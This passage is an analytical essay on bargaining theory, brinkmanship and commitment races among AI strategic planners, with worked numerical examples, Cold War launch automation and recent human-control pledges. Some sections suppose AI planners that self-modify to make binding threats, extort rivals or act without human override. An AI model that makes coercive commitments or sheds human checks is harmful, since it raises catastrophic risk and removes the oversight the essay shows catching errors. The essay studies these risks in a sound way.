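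Crises happen when it is unclear which side will accept more risk, since each may then hope to outlast the other. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) was an early attempt to model this as a game in which the sides lack information about each other. In his simpler 2003 version, a crisis works like an auction in which the sides bid risk instead of money. The risk rises until one side backs down. Each side's bid is the most risk it will accept, and the higher bidder wins. Both sides run the same risk, which is the level reached when the lower bidder quits.

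A simple case of this model shows how much risk two rational sides will run. Suppose disaster has a payoff of −100 and yielding a payoff of 0, and the prize is worth between 0 and 20 to each side, with every value equally likely. Each side knows only its own value. A side that values the prize at 10 would accept a 9.1 percent risk of disaster for a certain victory. In equilibrium it quits at about 3.8 percent, because holding on longer would improve its chances of winning but not guarantee victory. On average, such a crisis carries a 3.1 percent chance of disaster. Powell's example has a similar gap between the risk a side would tolerate, 10 percent, and the risk it runs, only about 1.5 percent.

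Both sides would do better to toss a coin for the prize. The toss is worth 5 to a side that values the prize at 10, while the crisis is worth only about 2.5. Even a side that values the prize at 20, which nearly always wins the crisis, would get slightly more from the toss. But the loser of the toss could start a new crisis. Powell found the same problem with drawing lots for an indivisible prize.

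A side may also run more risk than it would have accepted at the outset. In the same example, a side that values the prize at 18 would at first accept at most a 15 percent risk in exchange for certain victory, yet it stays in until the risk reaches about 24 percent. This is rational because the risk it has already survived no longer matters, so at each moment it compares only the next small increase with the chance that the rival is about to quit. In roughly one crisis in 20, both sides are prepared to go past the level of risk that the less determined of them would have accepted at the start.

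The more resolute side doesn't always win. In the 2003 model, a side pushes harder if its rival thinks it is tough, and is more cautious if it thinks its rival is tough. A fairly weak side with a reputation for toughness can therefore outlast a stronger one. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) used a more complicated model in which the sides take turns, and found that greater resolve can even make a side less likely to win and leave it worse off on average. He concluded that "contest of resolve" is a misleading description of brinkmanship.

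### Whether better information would end it

If hidden limits cause these crises, good enough information should prevent them. An AI planner could study years of a rival's statements, exercises and budgets and work out what the rival would risk for an island. If both planners did this well, the side willing to risk less would yield at the start of every dispute, which might be unfair but would be safe.

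But the rival has reason to bluff, as in Fearon's account of war. In Powell's model, a side does better the more resolute others believe it to be, and a planner that writes speeches and schedules exercises can produce misleading evidence as quickly as the other planner can analyze it. It is much harder to fake resolve by staying in a crisis. The sides in the model learn about each other this way, but only by running the risk of disaster that better information was supposed to make unnecessary.

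One-sided information may not help much either. Suppose A learns from a spy that B will quit when the risk of disaster reaches 4 percent, and B doesn't know about the leak. If A values the prize at 10 and disaster at −100, its expected gain from waiting is 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6, so it waits, and both sides face the 4 percent risk.

Powell's 1988 paper also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. For example, A might overestimate B and always yield at once. If A then learns that the two are about equally determined, it has a reason to resist. In the 2003 model, too, the risk is low when one side is clearly more resolute and higher when the balance is uncertain, so more accurate information lowers the risk only if it makes clear who would win. If A's limit is 9.1 percent and B's is 9.5 percent, the planners would need extremely precise estimates to tell.

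The argument from better information seems to work best for lopsided disputes, which were less likely to become crises anyway. The argument might be stronger if each side could inspect the other's planner directly, but a government can still change its planner's objective or overrule it during the crisis.

### How much force to bring

In the models so far, the sides choose how much risk to run and the strength of their armies makes no difference. Real commanders often face a trade-off, because a larger force is more likely to win the local fight but also more likely to set off something worse. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds this trade-off to the model. Its main result is that a challenger brings less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

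An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. A values the territory at 10, and disaster would be a loss of 100 for either side. A can send a small force or a large one. If B resists, the small force wins 50 percent of the time and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, while the large force wins 90 percent of the time and carries a 6 percent risk. B may value the territory at 5 or at 90. At 5, it will fight the small force but yield to the large one. At 90, it will fight either.

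If B fights, the small force is worth 0.99 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 to A, and the large one is worth 0.94 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 2.46. The large force is the better choice only because it might make B give way without a fight, so A sends it if the chance of facing the determined B is below about 80 percent. If the large force carried an 8 percent risk of disaster instead of 6 percent, that limit would drop to about 62 percent.

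If A puts the chance at 70 percent, the extra danger makes A switch to the small force, which even the less determined B will fight. Large battles become less likely and small ones more likely. Strategists call the link between nuclear danger and lower-level fighting the stability-instability paradox, and Powell's model formalizes it.

Two works start from the trade-off between winning with conventional force and avoiding unwanted escalation. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models states that fight a conventional war over something they both want, knowing that it could turn nuclear by accident. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, a challenger needs a conventional operation that can succeed without escalating further than it wants. If that is right, a planner that is good at designing limited operations would give its government more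 chances to use force against a nuclear power. Each operation might be safer than a cruder one, but there could be many more of them.

### Threats in small steps

A can also start a crisis over a smaller prize if it has a less risky step available. If A's only way to frighten B carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, A can't use it for a prize worth 10, since the most risk it will accept for that prize is 9.1 percent. With a step that carries a 1 percent risk, A can start a crisis over a prize worth slightly more than 1.

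In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2008) found that small steps can also help keep the peace. In their model, an aggressor demands payments from a weaker side by threatening war, and neither side can make binding commitments. A steady stream of small payments works better than a single large one, because the aggressor could take the large payment and still attack, whereas attacking would end the stream. The stream can keep the peace even if the payments strengthen the aggressor, at least if, for both sides, each extra unit is worth as much as the one before. If extra units are worth less and less, a lasting agreement may be impossible.

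An aggressor has much more bargaining power if it can take a visible step that has only some chance of causing war. It can then extract payments even if war would hurt both sides. Suppose war would cost A and B 100 each, and both value a payment next year at nine-tenths of the same payment this year. B pays A 0.9 a year. If B ever refuses, A takes a step with a 1 percent chance of causing war. If A doesn't take the step, B never pays again.

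If B refuses, A loses 1 on average by taking the step but has a 99 percent chance of preserving future payments worth 8.1, so A takes it. Refusing would save B 0.9 but create a 1 percent chance of war, an average loss of about 0.92 even after subtracting the payments that war would end. B therefore pays, though the difference is small. A threat of certain war would fail here, because A would lose 100 by carrying it out and have no future payments left to protect.

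The outcome in this example depends on what each side expects. If B is sure that A will never take the step, and A is sure that B will never give in, neither acts, and this is also stable. Each side wants both to expect the outcome it prefers, and it can try to create that expectation by fully committing to a threat.

A planner that could measure and control small risks exactly might be very good at this kind of extortion. Measuring them would be hard because there has never been a nuclear war between nuclear powers from which to learn the odds. Controlling them exactly would also be hard. Suppose A's planner draws a random number that gives a 1 in 100 chance of recommending a launch. If it recommends one, someone still has to fire, and B never believed that A would choose its own ruin. The risk therefore has to come from something that A doesn't control at the decisive moment. B also has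 to believe that the risk is real. A could falsely claim that its missiles are on a hair trigger, but it would be harder to fake the presence of troops and ships in dangerous places.

Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff, who showed that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, the two sides quit sooner and run the same total risk. This assumes that each side can quit the moment it wants to. Suppose two planners exchange moves that add 0.1 percent of risk every minute, and a minister needs an hour to approve a planner's recommendation to withdraw. The wait will add almost 6 percent. Requiring a person to approve every move, including every step back, could therefore make a fast crisis more dangerous.

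### An objective that undercounts disaster

If officials count only the damage to military targets when they write a planner's objective, or underestimate what a nuclear strike would do, the planner will accept a higher risk of disaster. With a prize worth 10, a planner that counts disaster as a loss of 50 will accept a risk of up to 16.7 percent. If the actual loss would be 100, its government's expected payoff from running that risk is 0.833 × 10 − 0.167 × 100, or about −8.3, compared with a payoff of zero from yielding.

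When both sides undercount the cost of disaster, neither gains an advantage. In the simple auction described above, halving that cost in both planners' objectives raises the average risk of disaster from 3.1 to 5.9 percent, while each side wins as often as before. If only one side undercounts and the other finds out, that side will get its way more often. A government might therefore undercount deliberately, gambling that its rival won't do the same.

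Even a genuine reduction in D raises the risk. Powell concluded that a planned American national missile defense would probably increase the chance of nuclear weapons striking the United States unless it was extremely effective, because the country would be hurt less by an attack and so would press harder in crises. Powell stresses that this holds even if no one overrates the defense. A planner whose D is too low also presses harder, but has no defense to reduce the damage.

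### The machine as the source of the risk

A government can also let a machine create the risk. The Soviet Union came close to this during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand." *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

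Perimeter was only partly automatic, since a person made the final decision. It was a tool of deterrence rather than brinkmanship, since its purpose was to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate if attacked.

Automation can also add risk that nobody intended. Schwartz and Horowitz mention VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the likelihood of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Its biased output contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. The same year, another Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a computer error and didn't pass it on.

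Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether a government could use automation to coerce others. Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats achieve much beyond protecting one's own territory. The skeptics argue that nobody believes a leader would invite nuclear retaliation for a smaller goal. A computer that launches automatically might solve this problem, because it would weigh the consequences only if programmed to. Handing over the launch decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken, where the other driver can see it.

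The comparison fits a simple trigger better than a strategic planner. A planner whose objective includes the harm from a disaster would rate launching as the worst option when the time came to carry out the threat. To make the threat credible, a government would have to give the planner an objective that leaves out that harm, or give control of the launch to a much simpler machine.

To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom with preregistered hypotheses. The scenario takes place in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. All participants first read a version in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft. They then read one in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. In one form of this threat, people decide whether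 to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems launch automatically if they detect missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this automatic system is turned on.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each form of the explicit threat. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After either explicit threat, 56 percent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake 13 points higher. Of those who read about the automated system, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 percent of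 those who read that Putin would decide.

In this first study, the automated version included an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. That wording may have exaggerated the difference, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for the second study, which they ran in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether people wanted to give in.

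The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament, which makes it the most relevant to how governments would react. It used the milder wording and showed each member both forms of the explicit threat.

| Average answer from members of Parliament | Vague warning | Explicit, people decide | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
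| Opposition to crossing it (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO doesn't cross it | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made the members about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a statistically significant difference. But they didn't find the automated threat significantly more believable or think an accident significantly more likely. This doesn't fit the theory well, because automation is supposed to work by making nuclear use seem more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been more cautious because they were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation, if either, is right.

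The last row of the table also raises a doubt about the strategy. A target has reason to obey only if obeying makes it safer. By the members' average estimates, respecting the line lowers the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points if people decide and by about 11 if a computer does. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help a coercer by frightening the target, but a computer that might fire even after the target complies gives the target slightly less reason to do so, unless complying would get the computer switched off.

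The results also come from a hypothetical case in which intelligence agencies have already settled whether the system is real. In a real crisis, a government would have to judge this for itself, knowing that its rival benefits from pretending to have one. The threat in the surveys is an automatic response to crossing a fixed line, so it is closer to full commitment than to a risk that rises step by step. The experiments give some support to the worry that governments could be tempted to automate, but the advantage looks small among members of Parliament. In the first study, explicit threats of both kinds also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favor more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less, and a country that made such threats would face those attitudes for years.

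### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that have made similar policy commitments. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not on their list.

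These are statements of policy. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches on its own but haven't formally committed to giving it up. The surrounding agreements have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House nonetheless thinks AI may be one of the more promising subjects for new nuclear agreements, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement therefore wouldn't become obsolete as fast as the software.

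The 2024 statement covers the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. It doesn't cover the software that interprets warnings, proposes targets or advises a leader on how far to push a crisis. It also doesn't cover conventional moves, which are the usual way of raising the risk in brinkmanship. The statement has no means of verification. A government that wanted the benefits of an automated threat would have to break the promise openly, since the threat can't frighten a rival that doesn't know about it.

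In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications. Good communications make a dangerous move less likely to cause a war by misunderstanding. That also makes the move a weaker threat, so a side practicing brinkmanship may be slow to respond when the other side makes contact.

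In November, President Donald Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons. But Bessent said the ban on autonomy applies to "major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*), and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

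In brinkmanship, a great deal depends on which moves count as "major." A planner could recommend ten moves, such as a closer patrol or a higher alert level, that each carry a 0.5 percent risk of disaster. An officer could approve each one as minor, though together they would carry a risk of almost 5 percent.

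## Racing to make binding threats

Brinkmanship leaves the outcome partly to chance. A side may get its way without that risk if it can make a commitment, meaning a binding restriction on its own future choices that the other side can learn of. In the territorial dispute, where the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.75, suppose A locks its planner into fighting unless A gets 0.74. B would have 0.26 by giving in and 0.25 by fighting, so it gives in. If B had first locked its own planner into fighting if A takes more than 0.51, A would have settled for 0.51. Whoever commits first gets nearly all the benefit of avoiding a war.

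If both commit before either learns that the other has, they fight. This danger might make them careful. Suppose they would settle in the middle, at 0.625, if neither committed.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| **A commits** | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.25 |

A loses only 0.01 by committing if B has already committed, and gains 0.115 if B hasn't. A therefore does better to commit unless it is at least 92 percent sure that B has already done so, and the same goes for B. More modest demands would make both sides more careful, because the less one side demands, the more the other loses by clashing instead of giving in. If A would insist on 0.65 and B would hold A to 0.60, each side would get 0.10 less from a clash than from giving in, and should commit only if it puts the chance that the other has committed below 20 percent.

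### Bullies and cowards

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described how rational agents can end up in a commitment race, each hurrying to bind itself before the other does. His argument concerns "consequentialists", a word he uses more narrowly than philosophers do, for agents that choose only by expected consequences and give no weight to how the choice arose. If a rival deliberately worsens a consequentialist's options by making a threat, the consequentialist treats those options as it would treat bad weather. A strategic planner whose objective includes only territory and losses fits this description.

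Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would turn out worse. Threats therefore work well against them, so each has a reason to act before a threat arrives and make itself unable to give in.

The advantage in this race depends on the order in which each side learns things, which may differ from the order in which they happen. If A's planner commits on Monday and B's planner commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, A gains nothing from being a day ahead. But if A's planner predicts that B will install a planner next year that ignores all threats, A has no reason to threaten B. B's commitment then influences A before B has made it, because predicting a rival's commitment can have the same effect as receiving its ultimatum.

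This gives each side a reason to commit early in its thinking. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to grab a growing pot of money. Both would gain by letting it grow, but each wants to grab it just before the other does, so one may grab it while it is still small. In a commitment race, the two sides give up time to learn and think.

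One objection is that a highly capable planner wouldn't do anything so stupid. Kokotajlo replies that the planner would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing early, and that this advantage would push it to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, possibly before it had become very wise. Another objection is that an AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly reasons to hurry, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but doesn't want to count on it. He called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, though in 2020 he added that the problem was among the most important to think about.

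### What economists had already found

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to concede. In one of his examples, union leaders stir up their members to insist on $2 an hour. The leaders can then tell the employer that they can't accept less, because they no longer control the members or would lose their positions if they tried. If the employer has also bound itself to a lower wage, the two sides deadlock.

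In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, the economist Vincent Crawford (1982) turned this idea into a formal model. Each side makes a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to stick to its own or back down and take a penalty. A side learns the size of its own penalty only after making its demand, and it doesn't know the other's. The two can end up with no deal even though a deal would be better for both. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that some risk of this is unavoidable when large penalties are unlikely. If a side will probably be able to back down with only a small penalty, a bold demand is a good gamble. Both sides may therefore make one, and occasionally both find that the penalty for backing down is too large.

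A government could get into this position by announcing that its planner will reject anything below 0.7. It might expect to overrule the planner if necessary, then find that doing so would mean public humiliation.

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied a version in which each side can give up a small part of its payoff to attempt a commitment, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Suppose that two flexible sides split the prize equally, a committed side can take everything from a flexible one, and two committed sides get nothing. If q is 0.9 and B stays flexible, A gets 0.95 on average by trying to claim everything and 0.5 by staying flexible. If B tries to claim everything, A gets 0.095 by trying and 0.05 by staying flexible. A does better by trying in either case, and so does B. Conflict occurs if both attempts succeed, which has probability q², or 0.81 in this example.

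| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict | Each side's average share, before the cost of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.495 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.095 |

Both sides would do better if each committed to claiming half. But if one side commits to half, the other can stay flexible and still get half, while avoiding the drawbacks of committing. And if the other side is going to stay flexible, the first does better by claiming everything.

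If attempts to commit never fail, a side gains nothing by committing when it is sure its rival will claim everything. One side may then take the whole prize without a fight, although another possible outcome still has a high probability of conflict. At least in this model, software that makes commitments fairly reliable could therefore be more dangerous than software that makes them perfectly reliable.

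*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the result applies when the sides can attempt commitments only before negotiating and can't be certain of success. The model also treats conflict as no worse than getting nothing. If war would instead harm each side by ten times the value of the prize, a side that expects its rival to attempt a commitment should do the same only if attempts succeed less than about 5 percent of the time. The prospect of a ruinous war should therefore discourage attempts, provided that each side's objective includes the damage from war.

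In a later model, *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random and flexible sides can make new ones. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in case the other's commitment lapses first. This is similar to the auction of risk in brinkmanship, but here the harm from holding out is a delayed agreement.

### Two notions of fairness

Two AI systems can clash even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

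Both solutions are respected definitions of a reasonable deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose no deal is worth 0 to both sides, and the best available deals give A a payoff of a and B a payoff of 1 − a². The Nash solution maximizes the product a(1 − a²), which is largest when 3a² = 1, so A gets 0.577 and B gets 0.667. Each side could gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal payoffs. Solving a = 1 − a² gives 0.618 for each.

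| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |

If each side commits to rejecting any deal that gives it less than its preferred solution would, A insists on 0.618 and B on 0.667. A deal that gives A 0.618 leaves B at most 0.618, so no deal satisfies both. Each side gets 0, even though the two solutions differ by only about 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B.

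This is a poor gamble for a side that anticipates the conflict. A could have accepted 0.577, so insisting on 0.618 is better for A only if the chance that B has committed to the Nash solution is below 1 − 0.577/0.618, or 6.6 percent. For B, the corresponding limit is 7.3 percent. The disaster therefore requires both sides to commit without thinking much about whether an equally reasonable rival might define fairness differently, an oversight that a race makes more likely.

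Further study might not have led them to agree, because economists who derive a division from commitment tactics get different answers. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches a generalized Nash solution, which allows for unequal bargaining power. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024) starts from the cost of making concessions and arrives at the Kalai solution. This rule differs from Kalai–Smorodinsky, but its equal-gains form also gives each side 0.618 here. The designers of both planners could cite a published derivation for their demands.

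### Whether software can bind itself

People are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he points out how badly this could have gone if she had been able to commit to it. He expects AI systems to find commitment much easier, since it may only take a change to their code. An AI agent could also carry out a commitment with very complicated conditions, as Hammond and colleagues note, and could reliably erase a secret, which people can't do. A government's threat depends on ministers, officers and voters who may balk at carrying it out. A planner with direct control of weapons would remove many of those chances to reconsider.

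But a commitment works only if the rival learns of it and believes it. B normally can't see the code that A's planner runs, and if A hands over a copy, B can't be sure that A is using the same version. Hammond and colleagues note that the people who deploy an agent may misstate which one they are running, and they list cryptographic methods that might help, such as a proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't show that A's leaders will leave the planner in charge.

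A rival can also discourage binding threats by refusing to look for them. A reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that if one driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the other has no reason to throw out the steering wheel. States in a crisis could hardly do the same, because they need to watch for an attack.

Commitments that are hard to verify should be less useful for extortion, and Tatur's result suggests that weak ones lead toward a compromise. But in the example with a 10 percent chance of success, both sides still end up committed one time in a hundred, which is a considerable risk if the result is nuclear war. Perhaps the worst case is a commitment that binds A's planner but that B takes for a bluff, because A then gets no benefit from the threat and has to carry it out anyway.

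### The same lock for promises and threats

A reliable way of binding planners could also prevent wars. In the earlier example of a rising power, B fights now because it can't rely on A to limit its later demands. If A could lock its planner into never demanding more than 0.6, B would keep 0.4 a year, worth 4.0 in total, compared with 3.85 from fighting. A would get 6.0, compared with 5.9 from fighting, so both would prefer this deal to war.

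The ability to make binding commitments helps with threats as well as cooperation, which is why Hammond and colleagues call it "dual-use." Ransomware, for example, would be more effective if criminals could guarantee to restore a victim's files after payment. States with AI-controlled weapons might coerce others more often if they could make credible threats tied to complicated demands. A cooperative commitment can also backfire if others exploit it. The report gives the lighthearted example of Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose offer of unlimited shrimp some people blamed for its bankruptcy.

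A planner may also carry out a threat by mistake. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues want people to stay involved in high-stakes decisions, but they recognize that some threats may be credible only if nobody can intervene. A government that wants to coerce a rival therefore has a reason to remove the people who might catch a false alarm.

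They also suggest designing agents that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. This would help with mistakes, but if B knows that A's planner will renegotiate under pressure, B has a reason to apply pressure and can rely less on A's promises.

### Reputation and random refusal

Reputation gives even a consequentialist a reason to resist threats. As Kokotajlo says, a child who hands over lunch money to a bully may face the same demand tomorrow. Suppose A demands 0.1 from B every year, and each year's payment counts nine-tenths as much as the previous year's. B would lose 1.0 in total by paying forever. If refusing once would end the demands, B should refuse only if the threatened harm is below 1.0. Reputation therefore protects B against small threats but not devastating ones, and Kokotajlo expects AI to make devastating threats easier.

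A threatener has a reputation too, since carrying out one threat makes the next more believable. Hammond and colleagues think building this reputation will often be a poor strategy, because a side has to bear the losses from carrying out its threats and avoid punishment afterward. Two nuclear powers couldn't survive carrying out many threats against each other. Repeated interaction also doesn't guarantee a fair division. Under the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, many different divisions can be stable if the players expect them, and Kokotajlo argues that the side that commits first may still be able to impose the division it prefers.

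Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a different defense in a reply to Kokotajlo. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree, and one demands $6 when the other considers $5 fair. The second player accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The demand for $6 is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so the first player would have done better to ask for $5, no matter how early it demanded $6.

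When two sides disagree about what is fair, this rule would make conflict much less likely than rigid commitments, which made it certain. If A demands 0.618 and B thinks A deserves only 0.577, B can make the demand unprofitable by refusing it only slightly more than 6.6 percent of the time.

The rule works less well in the territorial dispute, because war is not much worse for A than a settlement. Suppose B thinks that A should get 0.625 and A demands 0.74. A expects 0.5 from a war, so B has to fight about 48 percent of the time to remove A's gain. If war would instead leave A worse off by ten times the territory's value, and A demanded all of it when half was fair, B would need to refuse only about 5 percent of the time. Each such demand would still carry about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

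Refusal also deters only a rival that anticipates it. If A's planner has already committed without considering how B would respond, B's refusal may start a war that benefits nobody. At that point, giving in has better consequences, so a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense wouldn't follow the rule. He agreed with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that the systems people build would. A rival could also adopt a rule that punishes B for having the wrong idea of fairness, and then each side would be trying to discipline the other.

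### Choosing a policy before learning anything

Updateless decision theory is a more general way of resisting threats. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. The standard illustration is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the organizer asks a player for $100. If it lands tails, the organizer pays the player $1,000, but only if the player would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. But a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless player pays. Similarly, an updateless planner might refuse to give in to a threat because a policy of refusing discourages threats from rivals who can predict it.

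Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that this doesn't end commitment races, because the best policy depends on what the planner believes at the start. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, standing firm is better if the rival has less than a 10 percent chance of standing firm. Two planners that both start with an estimate of 5 percent will both stand firm and collide. Each could avoid this by making its move depend on the other's. But if a planner is known to yield to a firm rival, the rival has a reason to stand firm, so guarding against collisions makes the planner easier to exploit.

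Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, since they can learn anything and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that they can learn, but he thinks it is hard to decide which later actions should depend on what they learn, because the answer varies with an agent's initial beliefs. Two planners with different beliefs could adopt incompatible policies, as the two with different notions of fairness did.

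Greater intelligence might not help much either. A smarter system will find it easier to beat a person at Go but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks reaching an efficient agreement is like playing the copy, because more capable rivals are better at coordinating but also at tricking each other out of a larger share. This is a good reason not to assume that capable planners will solve the problem, though it doesn't show that they will fail. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was also less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory.

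### Thinking first and looking later

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), was more optimistic. It argued that there is no real hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided that it commits before learning what its rival has chosen. Since its rival will probably do the same, each has a reason to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

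If the demands overlap slightly, graduated penalties can keep the damage small. In the post's example, two sides each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. The process ends with 47 percent for each. The extra penalty is needed because a side could otherwise demand 70 percent at no risk, hoping its rival had asked for only 30.

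Larger overlaps would leave both sides with much less. Under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 60 percent would end up with 20 percent each, and at two-thirds they would have nothing left. The scheme also requires damage that each side can deliver in small, measured amounts, which might be possible with trade penalties but probably not with a nuclear exchange.

Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument that there is no hurry. An agent might benefit from adding an exception to its commitment and yielding to any rival that had made itself immovable before learning of the exception. Yielding avoids a fight, and the exception can't have tempted the rival to become immovable. But then becoming immovable without much thought may again be the best strategy. The author still considered the graduated penalties useful for keeping a small overlap from becoming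 a disaster.

The argument also applies better to distant superintelligences than to states. The agents in the post learn about each other by running simulations, which they can put off until they are ready. Rival governments watch each other all the time, and a crisis may have a deadline.

Kokotajlo has since become fairly hopeful, though he still treats the problem as a priority. In later comments, he argued that an agent that understands commitment races has good reason to stop being a pure consequentialist. Evolution, culture or training also usually gives people and AI systems some defenses against exploitation, and bullying is less rewarding when more potential victims will resist. A young AI system could postpone thinking about what hostile rivals might commit to until it had worked out a good general approach to bargaining. He also noted that kidnapping is fairly rare because governments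 suppress it, even though most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative.

Some of these reasons are weaker for strategic planners. Rival states have no higher government to suppress extortion between them. Kokotajlo thought agents would rarely start out as pure consequentialists unless someone specifically built them that way, but a planner that maximizes a written objective in one crisis might be one. Its designers could give it a rule against rewarding threats, but they would have to define a threat, and the rival's designers might define it differently.

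## Pricing programs that spiralled and pricing programs that held back

Nobody has yet observed two AI planners in a real war scare, but rival pricing programs have competed in shops for years, and economists can rerun such contests thousands of times. Two simple programs once drove the price of a textbook above $23 million, while others have learned to avoid price wars without anyone telling them to.

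### A book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, profnath for $1,730,045.91 and, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, bordeebook for $2,198,177.95. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he kept reloading the page and worked out what was happening.

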